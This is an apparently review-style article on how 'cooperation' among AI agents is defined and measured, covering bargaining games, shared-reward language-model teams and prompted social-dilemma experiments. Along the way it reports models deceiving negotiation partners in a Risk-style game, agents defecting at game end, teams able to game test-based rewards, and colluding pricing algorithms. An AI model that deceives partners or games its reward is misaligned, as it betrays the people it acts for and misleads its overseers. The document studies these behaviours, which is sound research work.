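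Neither player can gain by choosing a different concert from the other, so there is no temptation to defect as in the prisoner's dilemma. But either concert could reasonably count as the cooperative choice. Bach is better by utilitarian welfare because it gives the higher total, 5 against 4. Stravinsky is better by egalitarian welfare because the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. Alternating between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product and so are best by Nash welfare. If the payoffs were symmetrical, two strangers could settle the choice fairly with a coin toss that both could see, and this would satisfy all three standards, but here it satisfies only Nash welfare.

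The researchers trained agents on a repeated version of the game with LOLA, in which each agent takes its partner's learning into account. Over 40 runs, agents that had trained together averaged rewards of 2.69 and 1.34 per round. Agents paired with partners from different runs averaged only 1.30 and 0.70, because some runs had settled on Bach, some on Stravinsky and some on alternating. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from different runs still cooperated.

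The failure was complete with a version of tit-for-tat designed for complex games, which trains one policy to maximize a chosen measure of welfare and another to punish, and switches to the second when it detects a defection. Two agents that both maximized the total payoff earned about 4 and 1, even when they came from different training runs. Two agents that both used a measure that penalizes inequality earned 2 each. When one of each kind met, both earned 0, even though neither was exploiting the other and each was pursuing an outcome that was good for both by a standard many people would accept.

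Retraining one agent against its own training partner would not have revealed this problem. If both always choose Bach, a player that switches to Stravinsky gets 0, so neither can gain by switching. The agents pass the test but can still fail completely with an unfamiliar partner. In a mismatched pair, either player could gain by switching, and its partner would gain as well. Cross-play between teams with a shared reward can fail for a similar reason, but any convention serves those agents equally well if they all use it, whereas in a bargaining problem each agent's reward also depends on which convention they share.

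The disagreement can also be mistaken for defection. In a second game, a variant of Coins, both players must step on a "cooperation" coin together to collect it, and one of them benefits more than the other. Each player can also collect "disagreement" coins of its own colour without the other's help. Always sharing the cooperation coin gives the highest total reward, but a player concerned with equality may think it fair for the one who benefits less to sometimes take a disagreement coin. The tit-for-tat agents classified some of these moves as defections and punished them. As in the concert game, agents from separate runs did slightly worse together when they had trained on the same measure of welfare, and much worse when they had trained on different ones.

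Stastny and colleagues propose "norm-adaptive" agents, which accept several measures of welfare. If an agent detects that its partner is following a different acceptable measure, it chooses again from its own set. It punishes only moves that are consistent with none of its measures. In the concert game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable measure in common.

A stubborn partner can take advantage of this flexibility. The March draft illustrates this with agents that announce which measures they accept and then choose at random among those they share. If each accepts both Bach and Stravinsky, player 1 averages 3 and player 2 averages 1.5. If only player 1 insists on its preferred concert, it gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If only player 2 insists, both get 2. If both insist, they fall back on a default that gives player 1 1.0 and player 2 0.3. Each principal does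 best when its agent insists and the other gives way, and worst when both insist. These payoffs have the structure of Chicken, so choosing how flexible an agent should be is a social dilemma, even though the concert game itself is not.

The proposed remedy also assumes that agents know each other's payoffs, since they need this information to recognize which measure of welfare a partner is following. Agents trained by separate companies often won't have it, and a company that expects flexible partners may gain by misrepresenting its own agent's payoffs.

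## Applying the checks to language-model agents

Large language models can also act as agents that read a prompt, reply in text and may use tools, for instance to run code. Researchers describe at least three arrangements of these agents as cooperation, and the earlier checks give a different result for each.

| Arrangement | What training rewarded | Where the payoffs come from | Who bears a loss |
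|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a team on a joint result | The team's result | The training reward | The developer or its customer |
| A model plays a game that its prompt describes | Predicting text and being a good assistant | The prompt and the game's rules | Usually nobody |
| Agents act for principals with different interests | Usually not the task at hand | The principals' interests | One of the principals |

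### Teams trained on one outcome

In 2025, Shuo Liu, Christopher Amato and colleagues formulated collaboration between language models as a Dec-POMDP, which models a team whose members share one reward but have separate observations. A later revision of *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarizes how the parts of a Dec-POMDP correspond to a conversation. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) gives the full correspondence.

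| Dec-POMDP | Team of language models |
|---|---|
| Observation | The prompt that one agent receives |
| History | The agent's earlier prompts and responses, as far as they fit in its context window |
| Action | One complete response, up to a maximum length |
| State | The state of the task, including a part that only the users know |
| Horizon | The maximum number of turns |
| Reward | One number for the team, given all the responses |

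If a whole response counts as one action, a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible actions that are 100 pieces long. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, say that value-based methods, which include VDN and QMIX, are typically ineffective with this many actions. Most researchers instead adjust the probability of a response directly, according to how well the team did.

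In MAGRPO, a method Liu and Amato's group introduced in 2025, the team attempts the same task several times. Each attempt gets one score, and the algorithm subtracts the average across attempts from each score. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) explains that every agent's update uses this same difference. If the difference is positive, all the agents become more likely to respond as they did in that attempt.

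Two papers from autumn 2026 change parts of this scheme but keep the shared reward. Chen and colleagues give each agent a running summary of its beliefs about the task. The agent also learns to predict its partner's next action from this summary. In one test, two agents in the video game Minecraft start on opposite sides of a damaged bridge and have to repair it, although each sees only its own surroundings. Chen and colleagues report that their method beat a similar one without these summaries, especially in tasks with many turns.

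Liu and colleagues deal with tasks that have no reliable score. A person or a model compares two complete attempts by the team and picks the better one. The researchers then fit a reward function R for which the probability of preferring attempt τ to attempt τ′ is

1 / (1 + e^−(R(τ) − R(τ′))).

If two attempts differ by 1 in reward, the higher-scoring one is thus preferred about 73% of the time. Because the comparison is between whole attempts, the team also shares the learned reward. Training with this reward came close to the results obtained with a fixed, well-defined reward. But training mostly went badly when agents that saw only their own prompts learned from comparisons with solutions by a model that saw everything. Those solutions could rely on information the agents didn't have.

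In both formulations, the reward depends only on the part of the state that the system can access, which excludes what users keep to themselves. A team of coding agents can therefore earn the full reward by passing every test, even if the program isn't what the customer wanted. In that case the agents have no conflict with each other, but their reward differs from their principal's interest.

### Results of team training

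Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, trained teams whose members had roles such as planner, coder and tester. The joint reward combined the quality of the result, speed, compliance with rules, and a penalty for redundant messages. On 120 coding problems, the team passed 74.6% of the tests, compared with 61.3% for a single model and 68.1% for two agents working together in AutoGen, an existing framework.

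On 150 writing tasks, the trained team scored 98.7% for structure and style. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the joint reward with local rewards only, the score fell to 94.0% and the agents needed 12.1 turns instead of 8.3. This suggests that the shared reward helped the agents fit their work together. It doesn't show whether the local rewards gave any agent a reason to obstruct the others, because the paper doesn't report what an agent could have gained by doing so.

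The evidence is fairly weak. Qiu and colleagues present Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as their own, although it was already a standard training method. The improvement may come from training in general rather than from teamwork, and a single model trained on the same tasks would have been a useful comparison.

*Stronger-MAS* (2025) reports much larger gains on planning tasks, where accuracy rose from a baseline of 14–47% to 96.0–99.5%. The average gains in coding and mathematics were smaller, from about 4% to 18%. Like any team score, these figures don't measure whether an agent would cooperate when doing so lowers its own reward.

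### Idle agents in a trained team

Giving every agent the same update can reward one that contributed nothing. Suppose two models write a program together and make four attempts, which score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the best attempt receives +0.5. If one agent left its part blank in that attempt and the other wrote the whole program, the update makes the blank response more likely too. More attempts would correct this if blank responses usually lowered the score. But if the stronger agent always covers for its partner, blank responses don't lower the score, and the partner gets no training signal to contribute.

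Zhang's May 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, notes as a limitation of one method, MAGRPO, that it doesn't directly address free-riding. Elsewhere Zhang lists free-riding as a known failure under shared rewards and names a method aimed at it, SHARP. Zhang treats free riders and lazy agents as the same problem, but the idle agent in the example is only lazy, since it gains nothing at its partner's expense.

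SHARP supplements the team's reward with a credit for each agent based on its Shapley value. This value is the average amount the agent adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. If one agent could score 0.6 alone, its partner 0 alone, and the two together 0.6, the first gets all the credit. Calculating Shapley values for large teams takes a lot of computation because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with team size.

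With individual credit, the agents also no longer share exactly one reward. Suppose two agents each write half of a program, and each half is worth 0.5, so each agent gets a credit of 0.5. If the first agent also writes a copy of its partner's half, the program is still worth 1, but the first agent's credit rises to 0.75 and its partner's falls to 0.25. An agent trained on these credits would have a reason to duplicate work unless something offset the gain. Adding the team's reward to each agent's credit doesn't remove that reason, because duplication leaves the team's reward unchanged. A change meant to prevent idleness can therefore introduce a small conflict of interest, so a reader needs to repeat the reward check after any such change.

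Many published methods mix several rewards. Of the 51 works in the survey to which Zhang assigns a reward type, 10 have a purely shared reward and 15 a mixture. In Moonshot AI's Kimi Agent Swarm, one model learns to divide work among up to 100 others. Its reward has three parts: the quality of the final result, a bonus for work done in parallel, and a bonus for subtasks that finish. Moonshot AI reports that the weights of both bonuses fall to zero during training. If the parallel-work bonus remained, the model could raise its reward by starting helpers that do nothing useful. As with OpenAI Five, the final weights matter as much as the initial ones.

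### Payoffs in a prompt

Many experiments on cooperation in language models do not train the model on the game. The researchers describe the rules and payoffs in a prompt and record what the model does. The game may contain a social dilemma, but the model never learned to maximize its payoffs. It is therefore not a self-interested agent in the reinforcement-learning sense, even when researchers prompt it to act like one.

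*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, an early and influential example. It contains three dilemmas in which agents share a resource that regrows, and the agents can talk to one another. Only the largest models ever sustained the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Communication was essential to success. The survival figure comes from 2024 models, so it is a historical baseline and doesn't measure how current models perform.

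*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes each GovSim group as five agents running the same model. A group's success therefore shows that copies of one model can cooperate with each other. A group of different models, or of copies with different instructions, would be a harder test.

A collapse can come from selfishness or from failing to foresee the consequences. Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to 100. If each takes 10, the stock recovers fully. If one takes 20, only 40 fish remain, and the stock recovers to 80. If every agent then takes a tenth of the stock each month, each gets 8 fish instead of 10. The greedy agent gained 10 fish once but loses 2 every month afterward, so if more than five months remain, it harms itself too.

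GovSim includes a prompt that helps to separate these explanations by giving the agents the amount each can take before the resource starts to shrink. The prompt changes what they know but not their payoffs, so if they then preserve the resource, they failed earlier at least partly because they lacked foresight. Perolat and colleagues' single-agent run served the same purpose.

### Better reasoning and newer models

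*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, become free riders in public goods games. Their reasoning may still be correct. In the earlier four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, keeping the money is the best choice for a player that cares only about its own payoff.

The evidence is mixed. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, cite work from the same year in which reasoning models followed incentives more closely than chat models in games where agents help those with a good reputation. They suggest that better reasoning moves a model towards whatever the stated payoffs reward, which would be free-riding in some games and cooperation in others.

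One could test this by changing only the multiplier in the public goods game. A selfish player should keep its money when the multiplier is 1.6 but contribute when it is 5. A model that switches is following the payoffs. One that contributes in both cases may be following a general habit of cooperation, and one that keeps its money in both may have learned that free-riding is the clever answer to this kind of game.

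In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that competent assistants, each acting rationally for its own user, can produce poor outcomes for everyone. Downes and colleagues summarize the paper as finding that more recent models produce worse outcomes for society when individual gain takes priority over collective benefit. Newer models may simply be better at pursuing whichever goal takes priority, so the result doesn't mean that they are more selfish when nobody has told them what to value.

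Like Melting Pot, the Concordia contest tested agents in unfamiliar situations, but its agents used language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) examined how well these agents generalized in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. According to Downes and colleagues, few generalized across social environments with different structures, as one would expect if a model had read about strategies instead of learning them from consequences. But many Melting Pot agents that had learned from their own rewards also often did badly with unfamiliar partners. Poor generalization alone therefore doesn't show that a model lacks interests of its own.

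### Alliances in Cooperate to Compete

Agents that act for different principals may have to deal with one another while pursuing different goals. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) motivate their experiment in *Cooperate to Compete* with the example of a summit where AI agents negotiate for rival countries. No agent in the experiment has a principal. Each player pursues its own secret objective in a board game based on *Risk*, where players move troops and conquer territory.

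Four players compete on a map of 12 territories, and each must conquer two particular regions to win. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages and send up to two troops to help an opponent. Players can promise anything, and the only penalty for breaking a promise is how the others respond.

The researchers ran 82 games with one human and three AI players, then replayed the same starting positions with only AI players. They drew the AI players from six models in the Gemini, Grok and GPT families. Humans won 41.5% of their games, compared with 22.0% for the average AI player and 44.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same positions.

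Humans kept 65.4% of their agreements and the average AI player kept 70.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. O'Neill and colleagues describe humans as significantly less reliable partners than the models, but only the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7%, supports that claim. Although Gemini kept most of its agreements, it also deceived its partner in 31.2% of negotiations, judging by its own recorded reasoning.

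In a further set of 162 starting positions, the researchers changed one player's instructions or options and left the others alone.

| Change to one player | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Only one negotiating partner | 16.7% |
| Negotiate more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Seek more support | 30.9% |
| Use deception when necessary | 32.7% |

Negotiation clearly helped, although the drop with a single partner could be chance. The three improvements are moderately strong evidence that the instructions had an effect, since differences that large would occur about 2% to 4% of the time if they had none. When the player was told to deceive, its deception rate rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, and the share of agreements it kept fell from 70.6% to 62.2%.

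These experiments are a rough version of retraining one agent while its partners stay fixed. The new instruction raised the player's chance of winning by 10.5 percentage points, so a principal that cares only about winning has a reason to give it. The researchers tried just a few prompts, so the measured gain is a lower bound on the possible gain, as it is in the retraining tests.

However, the game fails the earlier test for a social dilemma among all four players. Only one player can win, so as long as every game has a winner, the players' chances add up to 100% and cooperation cannot make all four better off. Two allies can raise their combined chance only by lowering that of the other two. If all four principals told their agents to deceive, the average chance would still be 25%. *Cooperate to Compete* therefore tests temporary alliances in a contest. Studying a trade negotiation where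 both countries could gain from an honest agreement would require a different experiment.

### The Downes experiment

Downes and colleagues object to much of the research on prompted models. They argue that cooperation is a problem only for agents whose interests can conflict, and that a model trained to predict text has no interests, though it may describe a dilemma perfectly. The model learned from descriptions of people's choices without bearing the consequences, and those descriptions rarely include what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

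In earlier work, one open model, Llama-3-8B, showed a stronger tendency to cooperate before its training as an assistant than after it, so assistant training can't be the original source of the tendency. Earlier work also found that groups of language models can match the overall level of cooperation in human groups but lack the variety of individual behaviour found in human samples, which regularly include people who free-ride.

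Their own experiment had 540 agents, 180 from each of three models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. The agents played in groups of four for eight periods. According to the scenario, each group shared a store of materials that partly refilled after every period, and each agent could request between 0 and 36 units at a time. The researchers compared three conditions:

- In the stated condition, the prompt said that the materials went to the agent's region, but nothing carried over to the next period.
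- In the reserve condition, each agent began with 50 units, added whatever it requested and paid 20 per period. An agent whose reserve ran out left the game.
- In the narrative condition, the prompt told the same story without saying what happened to the materials.

An agent in the reserve condition had to pay 160 in total and started with 50, so it needed 110 from its requests, or 13.75 per period. After the game, each remaining agent stated how much it would request at each of ten levels of the others' average request. A free rider would request the maximum at every level.

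| Model | Ran out of reserves | Change in stated request when others take little | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 60 (22%) | No clear change | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 of 60 (25%) | 12.1 lower | 0 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 19 of 60 (32%) | 8.8 lower | 0 |

The third column compares the reserve condition with the stated one. Llama agents asked for 30 or more when the others took little, but about 18 once they had reserves to maintain. They seem to have aimed for a little more than they needed to survive. Downes and colleagues predicted this kind of shift for all three models and found it in two.

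None of the 493 agents that answered the questions stated a free rider's plan, in any condition. The other 47 ran out of reserves and could not answer, but they had requested the least, so they probably weren't free riders. In the human study that Downes and colleagues use, about 30% of people were free riders, although that study involved a different game.

The agents' actions were less uniform than their statements about what they would do. In the last period of the stated condition, Claude agents requested 17.7 units more than their average in the middle of the game, and Llama agents requested 9.2 more. Restraint could no longer preserve anything for a later period, so this looks like the end-of-game defection that a player following the described incentives would choose. An agent can thus answer the questions as a cooperator would and still take more when no later periods remain.

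The main problem is that the experiment contained no dilemma, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge. The program granted every request in full, even when the store was too small to cover it, and an empty store always refilled to 30 units, so it never collapsed. No agent could therefore affect what another received or whether it survived. The agents were like the two delivery robots in separate buildings, except that the prompt described a shared environment.

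An agent in the reserve condition could have requested 36 every time and survived comfortably without harming anyone. The agents that ran out helped no one by requesting less. Since there was no common resource to exploit, the absence of free riders isn't evidence that the models would resist exploiting one.

Downes and colleagues think these agents followed the cooperative story in the prompt instead of the payoffs in the program. That is plausible, but a simple miscalculation could explain some of the cases. Claude agents that failed requested an average of 13.4 units per period. An agent that requested that amount every period would have survived seven periods and fallen less than 3 units short of the eighth payment.

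Other explanations are also possible. The reserve condition added several things at once, including a running balance, arithmetic and the threat of removal, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. All the agents in a condition received the same prompt, which may be why their answers varied so little. Downes and colleagues propose a stronger experiment in which the store can run out, some agents see a balance that has no consequences, and others have different backgrounds and preferences.

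### Whether a model needs something at stake

The claim that language models have nothing at stake is most convincing as a criticism of using them to simulate people. A researcher studying why human groups punish free riders needs agents that act for reasons similar to people's, and a population without free riders is a poor substitute. Downes and colleagues direct their argument mainly at this use and accept that such models may be adequate for studying how conventions or opinions spread.

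In deployment, the principal has something at stake even if the model doesn't. If a company's purchasing agent gives up 5 and the supplier's agent gives nothing back, the company has lost 5. The loss is the same whether the supplier's agent wanted to keep the money or merely continued a familiar kind of text. The company and anyone assessing the risks of such agents therefore need to know how the agents behave under the incentives and instructions they will actually face.

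Prompted models respond to instructions and payoffs, sometimes strongly. In *Cooperate to Compete*, one instruction made deception about four times as common. In the Downes experiment, adding a reserve changed the plans of two models. But their responses don't always serve the principal's interest. For example, an agent that goes bankrupt to protect a resource nobody else depends on fails its principal and benefits no one.

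The stronger part of the objection concerns prediction. If a model cooperates because the prompt resembles stories in which people cooperate, rewording the prompt may change its behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. Downes and colleagues expect such cooperation to be fragile when a partner defects in a new way. Their experiment couldn't test this because no agent could exploit another. A researcher could test both predictions without settling whether the model has interests, first by rewording the prompt with the payoffs fixed, then by changing only the payoffs, and finally by replacing one partner with an agent trained to exploit the others.

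They also propose training models in mixed-motive games, so that a policy changes in response to the consequences of its actions. They predict that only models trained this way will show a human-like mixture of cooperators, free riders and punishers. Comparing them with prompted models would test the theory. The training would also produce some agents that have learned to free-ride, which is useful in a simulation but would be unwelcome to most principals' partners.

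Testing behaviour under stated incentives also has a weakness, because an agent may behave differently in a game than in other settings. O'Neill and colleagues observe that their harmless-looking board game elicited deception and betrayal that the models would refuse if asked directly. An agent that lies in a board game may be honest about a contract, and a refusal to deceive on request doesn't rule out deception in a negotiation that rewards it. A company that wants to know how its purchasing agent will behave should therefore test it on purchases, with realistic instructions and suppliers' agents it hasn't encountered before.

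## How claims about AI cooperation confuse the two meanings

When language models learn to cooperate as a coding team with one shared score, the experiment doesn't test whether they would treat parties with different interests fairly. A company choosing a purchasing agent might read only that language models have learned to cooperate, and conclude without that evidence that the agent will deal fairly with suppliers.

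There are few clear cases of researchers drawing such conclusions. Most recent papers state their setting plainly. Weis and colleagues, for instance, name self-interested agents in the first sentence of their abstract. Mistakes are more likely when people repeat a phrase from an abstract, a headline or the name of a benchmark without saying what setting it came from.

### From team success to good conduct among rivals

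Agents that do well on a shared reward have shown that they can coordinate. Concluding that they will also treat rivals well requires assuming that they would cooperate even if defecting earned them more reward, which training on a shared reward doesn't test.

It is hard to find a published paper that makes this inference outright, but the available evidence makes it tempting. According to *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call for research proposals, most groups of AI agents today are teams run by one principal, and systems in which agents of different principals interact are only beginning to emerge. Most practical experience therefore comes from teams. The call's *Out-of-Scope Topics* include solutions that require a single overseer to control all the agents, because these don't apply when there are several principals.

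Agents with almost identical interests can still behave very differently from a team. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses the quality of its part, from 0 to 7. The quality of the whole service, q, is the lower of the two. Each agent receives a reward of q plus any bonus. The agent that chose the lower quality gets a bonus of 4, or each gets 2 if they chose the same quality.

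If both choose 7, each gets 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 10 and its partner gets 6. The partner would get 8 by matching it at 6, but 9 by undercutting it at 5. Each agent has a reason to go one lower than the other until both choose 0, the only equilibrium, where each gets 2. If q alone were their shared reward, an agent that dropped from 7 to 6 would lose 1.

The argument also works on scales longer than 7, where a bonus of 4 is relatively smaller. If quality went up to 100, the agents could get 102 each but would still have a reason to undercut each other all the way down to 2. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms, including Q-learning, would end up at the bottom. A team trained on q alone could score perfectly, but that score would not show what the same agents would learn if they also received the bonus.

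### From high welfare to stable cooperation

A high total payoff shows that a group did well, but cooperation is stable only if no agent can gain by abandoning it. Li and colleagues use "stable" differently. In their proof, AgA steers agents to "stable fixed points", where a small change in the agents' policies makes the collective result worse. This definition doesn't involve any agent's own reward, so an agent at such a point may still gain by defecting. Li and colleagues define the term clearly, but someone who quotes only the phrase could easily take it to mean an equilibrium.

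*Corrupted by Reasoning*, the study of free-riding language models, shows what an average leaves out. In it, seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides them equally. Agents can also join an institution whose members may reward or punish one another. A member who spends one token can add 1 to another member's payoff or subtract 3 from it.

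Agents running Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and almost always joined the institution. Suppose all seven contribute that much and then one stops contributing. It keeps 18.7 tokens and loses only 4.3 from its share of the pool, for a gain of 14.4. Five punishment tokens from the others would cancel the gain, and withholding rewards might too. A researcher can't tell from the average contribution whether the others would do either, and would have to replace one agent with a free rider to find out.

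*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, a benchmark from Tewolde's team in which six language models play one another in games with payoffs stated in advance. Scores run from 0, when everyone defects, to 1 for the cooperative outcome. In the basic games, where defecting earned more, the average was 0.072. The researchers then simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, died out, and the average fell to 0.021. When contracts between the agents made cooperating more profitable, the average was 0.801 before selection and 0.999 after it.

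Even cooperation in equilibrium can fail between strangers, as Stastny and colleagues found with agents that had learned different fair outcomes.

### From defection to inability

An agent that defects in a dilemma may be doing what its payoffs reward. Its defection is evidence of an inability to cooperate only if it would have gained by cooperating or was trying to cooperate.

ScienceBlog's *Smarter AI Models May Be Selfish, Worse Team Players* reports on research at Carnegie Mellon University. In the game it describes, each agent has 100 points and can put them into a pool that is doubled and split evenly among the players. With four players, an agent that contributes 100 points gets 50 back from its own contribution. The research paper, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), reports that in a one-round game, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered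 directly, but in only 33% when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning.

With more reasoning, the model therefore moved towards the choice that is best for a selfish player. The phrase "team player" in ScienceBlog's headline suggests a different game, in which the agents are scored on their total. In that game, contributing would raise the score by 100, and withholding the contribution would be a mistake. The headline could confuse readers, but the article explains that the models often optimized their individual payoffs.

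The wording of *Corrupted by Reasoning* could mislead in a similar way. Its abstract says that reasoning models "struggle significantly with cooperation", and its introduction suggests that better reasoning may impair "cooperative capabilities". However, the paper states clearly that contributing nothing is the equilibrium. Agents running o1-mini contributed only 5.4 of their 20 tokens on average, but a selfish agent could contribute that little even if it were able to cooperate.

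For one model, though, "struggle" may be fair. Agents running o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting contributed 12.6 tokens on average but earned only 37 a round. Seven purely selfish agents, who contributed nothing and punished nobody, would have earned 40 each. The difference is probably due to what the o3-mini agents spent and lost on punishment.

CoopEval is better for separating incentives from ability because it keeps the models and basic games fixed and changes only the mechanism around them.

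| Mechanism | Average score in four social dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with the partner's recent history | 0.321 |
| Reputation, with the histories of earlier partners too | 0.227 |
| Repetition | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.801 |

Models that almost always defected without a mechanism mostly reached the cooperative outcome with contracts, so their defection in the basic games can't come from a general inability to cooperate. Incentives are a weaker explanation for reputation's low scores, because Tewolde and his co-authors prove that each of the four kinds of mechanism can make cooperation an equilibrium in such games. Tewolde suggests that agents find contracts easy to understand but have trouble interpreting long histories. He warns that other versions of the mechanisms could rank differently.

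Tewolde also reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas whether reasoning is switched on or off. So the contrast between reasoning and ordinary models, which was found in older systems such as o1 and GPT-4o, may no longer hold.

Papers on agents that learn from their own rewards use similar language. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) states that decentralized agents "struggle to learn to cooperate" in social dilemmas, and *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) states that they "may fail to coordinate effectively". Both make clear that individual incentives conflict with the group's interest. The first also proposes adding altruism and fairness to the agents' motives, which addresses their incentives rather than a lack of skill. But agents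 with conflicting incentives can also lack skill. In a repeated game, two selfish agents may fail to discover reciprocity even though both would gain from it, and in that case "struggle to learn" is accurate.

### From a label to a disposition

Calling a game, a training reward or a method "cooperative" doesn't show how an agent tends to treat others. In SocialJax, for example, the policies that Guo and colleagues call "cooperative" came from agents trained on a common reward. Those agents wouldn't necessarily accept a loss to help someone else.

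Readers can also miss a change of reward when a benchmark has a familiar name. The usual StarCraft battles reward the whole team equally, but Li and colleagues adapted one of them into Selfish-MMM2, where ten agents have mixed motives. Success in one version doesn't show what incentives an agent has in the other.

A benchmark built to require cooperation may not produce any. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) generates puzzles in which three agents try to escape from a layout. The fraction of agents that escaped rose during training, but the paper warns that this doesn't show that the agents learned to cooperate. At the test stage, exactly one agent escaped in 20% to 34% of episodes, while only 1.1% to 3.4% of episodes contained a cooperative event of any kind. Across the whole experiment, all three agents escaped in 332 of 15.75 million episodes.

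An agent that tends to cooperate with other agents isn't necessarily good for everyone else. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that when companies' pricing algorithms cooperate with one another, the result is collusion, and customers pay higher prices.

### Whether both kinds deserve the name

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set the agenda for cooperative AI, uses "cooperation" broadly. It defines the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Agents can do this when they have purely common interests or mixed motives, but not when they are in pure conflict.

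Pure conflict is rare among possible games. If two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and the players have some common interest in the great majority of them. Dafoe and colleagues thought that machine learning researchers still paid too much attention to pure conflict. They sorted multi-agent papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counted how often each kind was cited in each field. About 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to conflicting-interest work, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

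Keywords are a rough proxy, as the researchers say, and the figures cover only the conflicting-interest share of research up to 2020. They support the claim that the field neglected cooperation in the broad sense, but they don't show whether it favoured shared-reward teams over mixed motives.

The best argument for using "cooperation" broadly is that both kinds of problem require many of the same skills. Agents that share a reward still have to understand one another, communicate and settle on a convention, and if they fail, they lose the benefit of working together, just as agents that defect do. Conflict between agents' interests also varies in degree, so reserving the word for mixed-motive problems would separate problems that are nearly identical.

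Downes and colleagues use the word "cooperation" narrowly, treating it as a problem only where interests can conflict. The strongest reason for this narrow use is that people usually call an agent cooperative to predict what it will do when tempted, and a team with a shared reward provides no evidence about that. The example of two agents choosing a service quality is a good reply to the point about degrees, since even a slight conflict can turn the best outcome into the worst. But the narrow use departs from ordinary speech, in which two people carrying a sofa are cooperating even if neither would gain by dropping it.

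The practical disagreement is smaller than the dispute over the word suggests. Dafoe and colleagues place problems with several principals at the heart of cooperative AI, and say that issues of trust and commitment arise only with mixed motives. A summary by GovAI, an AI governance research organization, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, credits their paper with leading to the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation, which now gives priority to mixed motives.

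The Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum notes that mixed motives are common in real life and that commercial incentives already favour fully cooperative work. The foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) adds that the most important cooperation failures occur when agents have different objectives, so work on the fully cooperative setting is much less likely to score highly for impact.

The curriculum also addresses the objection that developers could simply make agents friendly. It argues that developers also have financial incentives to make agents strategic and hard to exploit. All these reasons bear on what to fund, but they don't settle what "cooperative" means. The Foundation itself still calls games with shared objectives "fully cooperative".

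*Cooperative AI three things that confused me as a beginner* says that people in the field have no single agreed definition, and its writer later added that they would now put more emphasis on mixed motives. Game theorists use "cooperative" in a further sense, for the study of coalitions that can enforce their agreements, so Conitzer and Oesterheld note that their own work on cooperation mostly belongs to noncooperative game theory. Since no definition is likely to become standard soon, researchers can avoid most of the confusion by writing "shared-reward team" or "self-interested agents" wherever the difference matters.

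### A reporting checklist

Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each cooperation mechanism, listing what it requires, what it guarantees, how they tested it and where it failed. A report on cooperating agents could do the same in a few lines:

1. **Reward.** State what each agent maximized at the end of training, including any weight on other agents' payoffs. If the rewards were mixed, say whether the weight was enough to remove the dilemma. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* gives a way to estimate this.
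2. **Temptation.** Give the gain from defecting in the version of the game that the agents played.
3. **Partners.** Say whether the agents met copies of themselves, their training partners or strangers.
4. **Stability.** Report the largest gain from deviating that a retrained agent found, how hard the researchers searched and what the others lost.
5. **Mechanism.** Name any contract, mediator or punishment, and who enforces it.
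6. **Ability.** If the agents defected, report how they did in a similar game where cooperating pays.
7. **Interests outside the game.** Say whether the agents have one principal or several, and whether anyone else bears a cost.

The table applies the checklist to three overbroad claims. The first is a reworded ScienceBlog headline. The other two are invented, but a reader could easily draw them from results described earlier.

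| Overbroad claim | Accurate version |
|---|---|
| Smarter AI models are worse team players. | In a one-round game where contributing lowered its own payoff, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials without step-by-step reasoning and in 33% with 15 steps. |
| Training on a team reward makes language models cooperative. | Models trained on a joint reward wrote better together than models trained on local rewards. The experiment didn't test them with partners who had other interests. |
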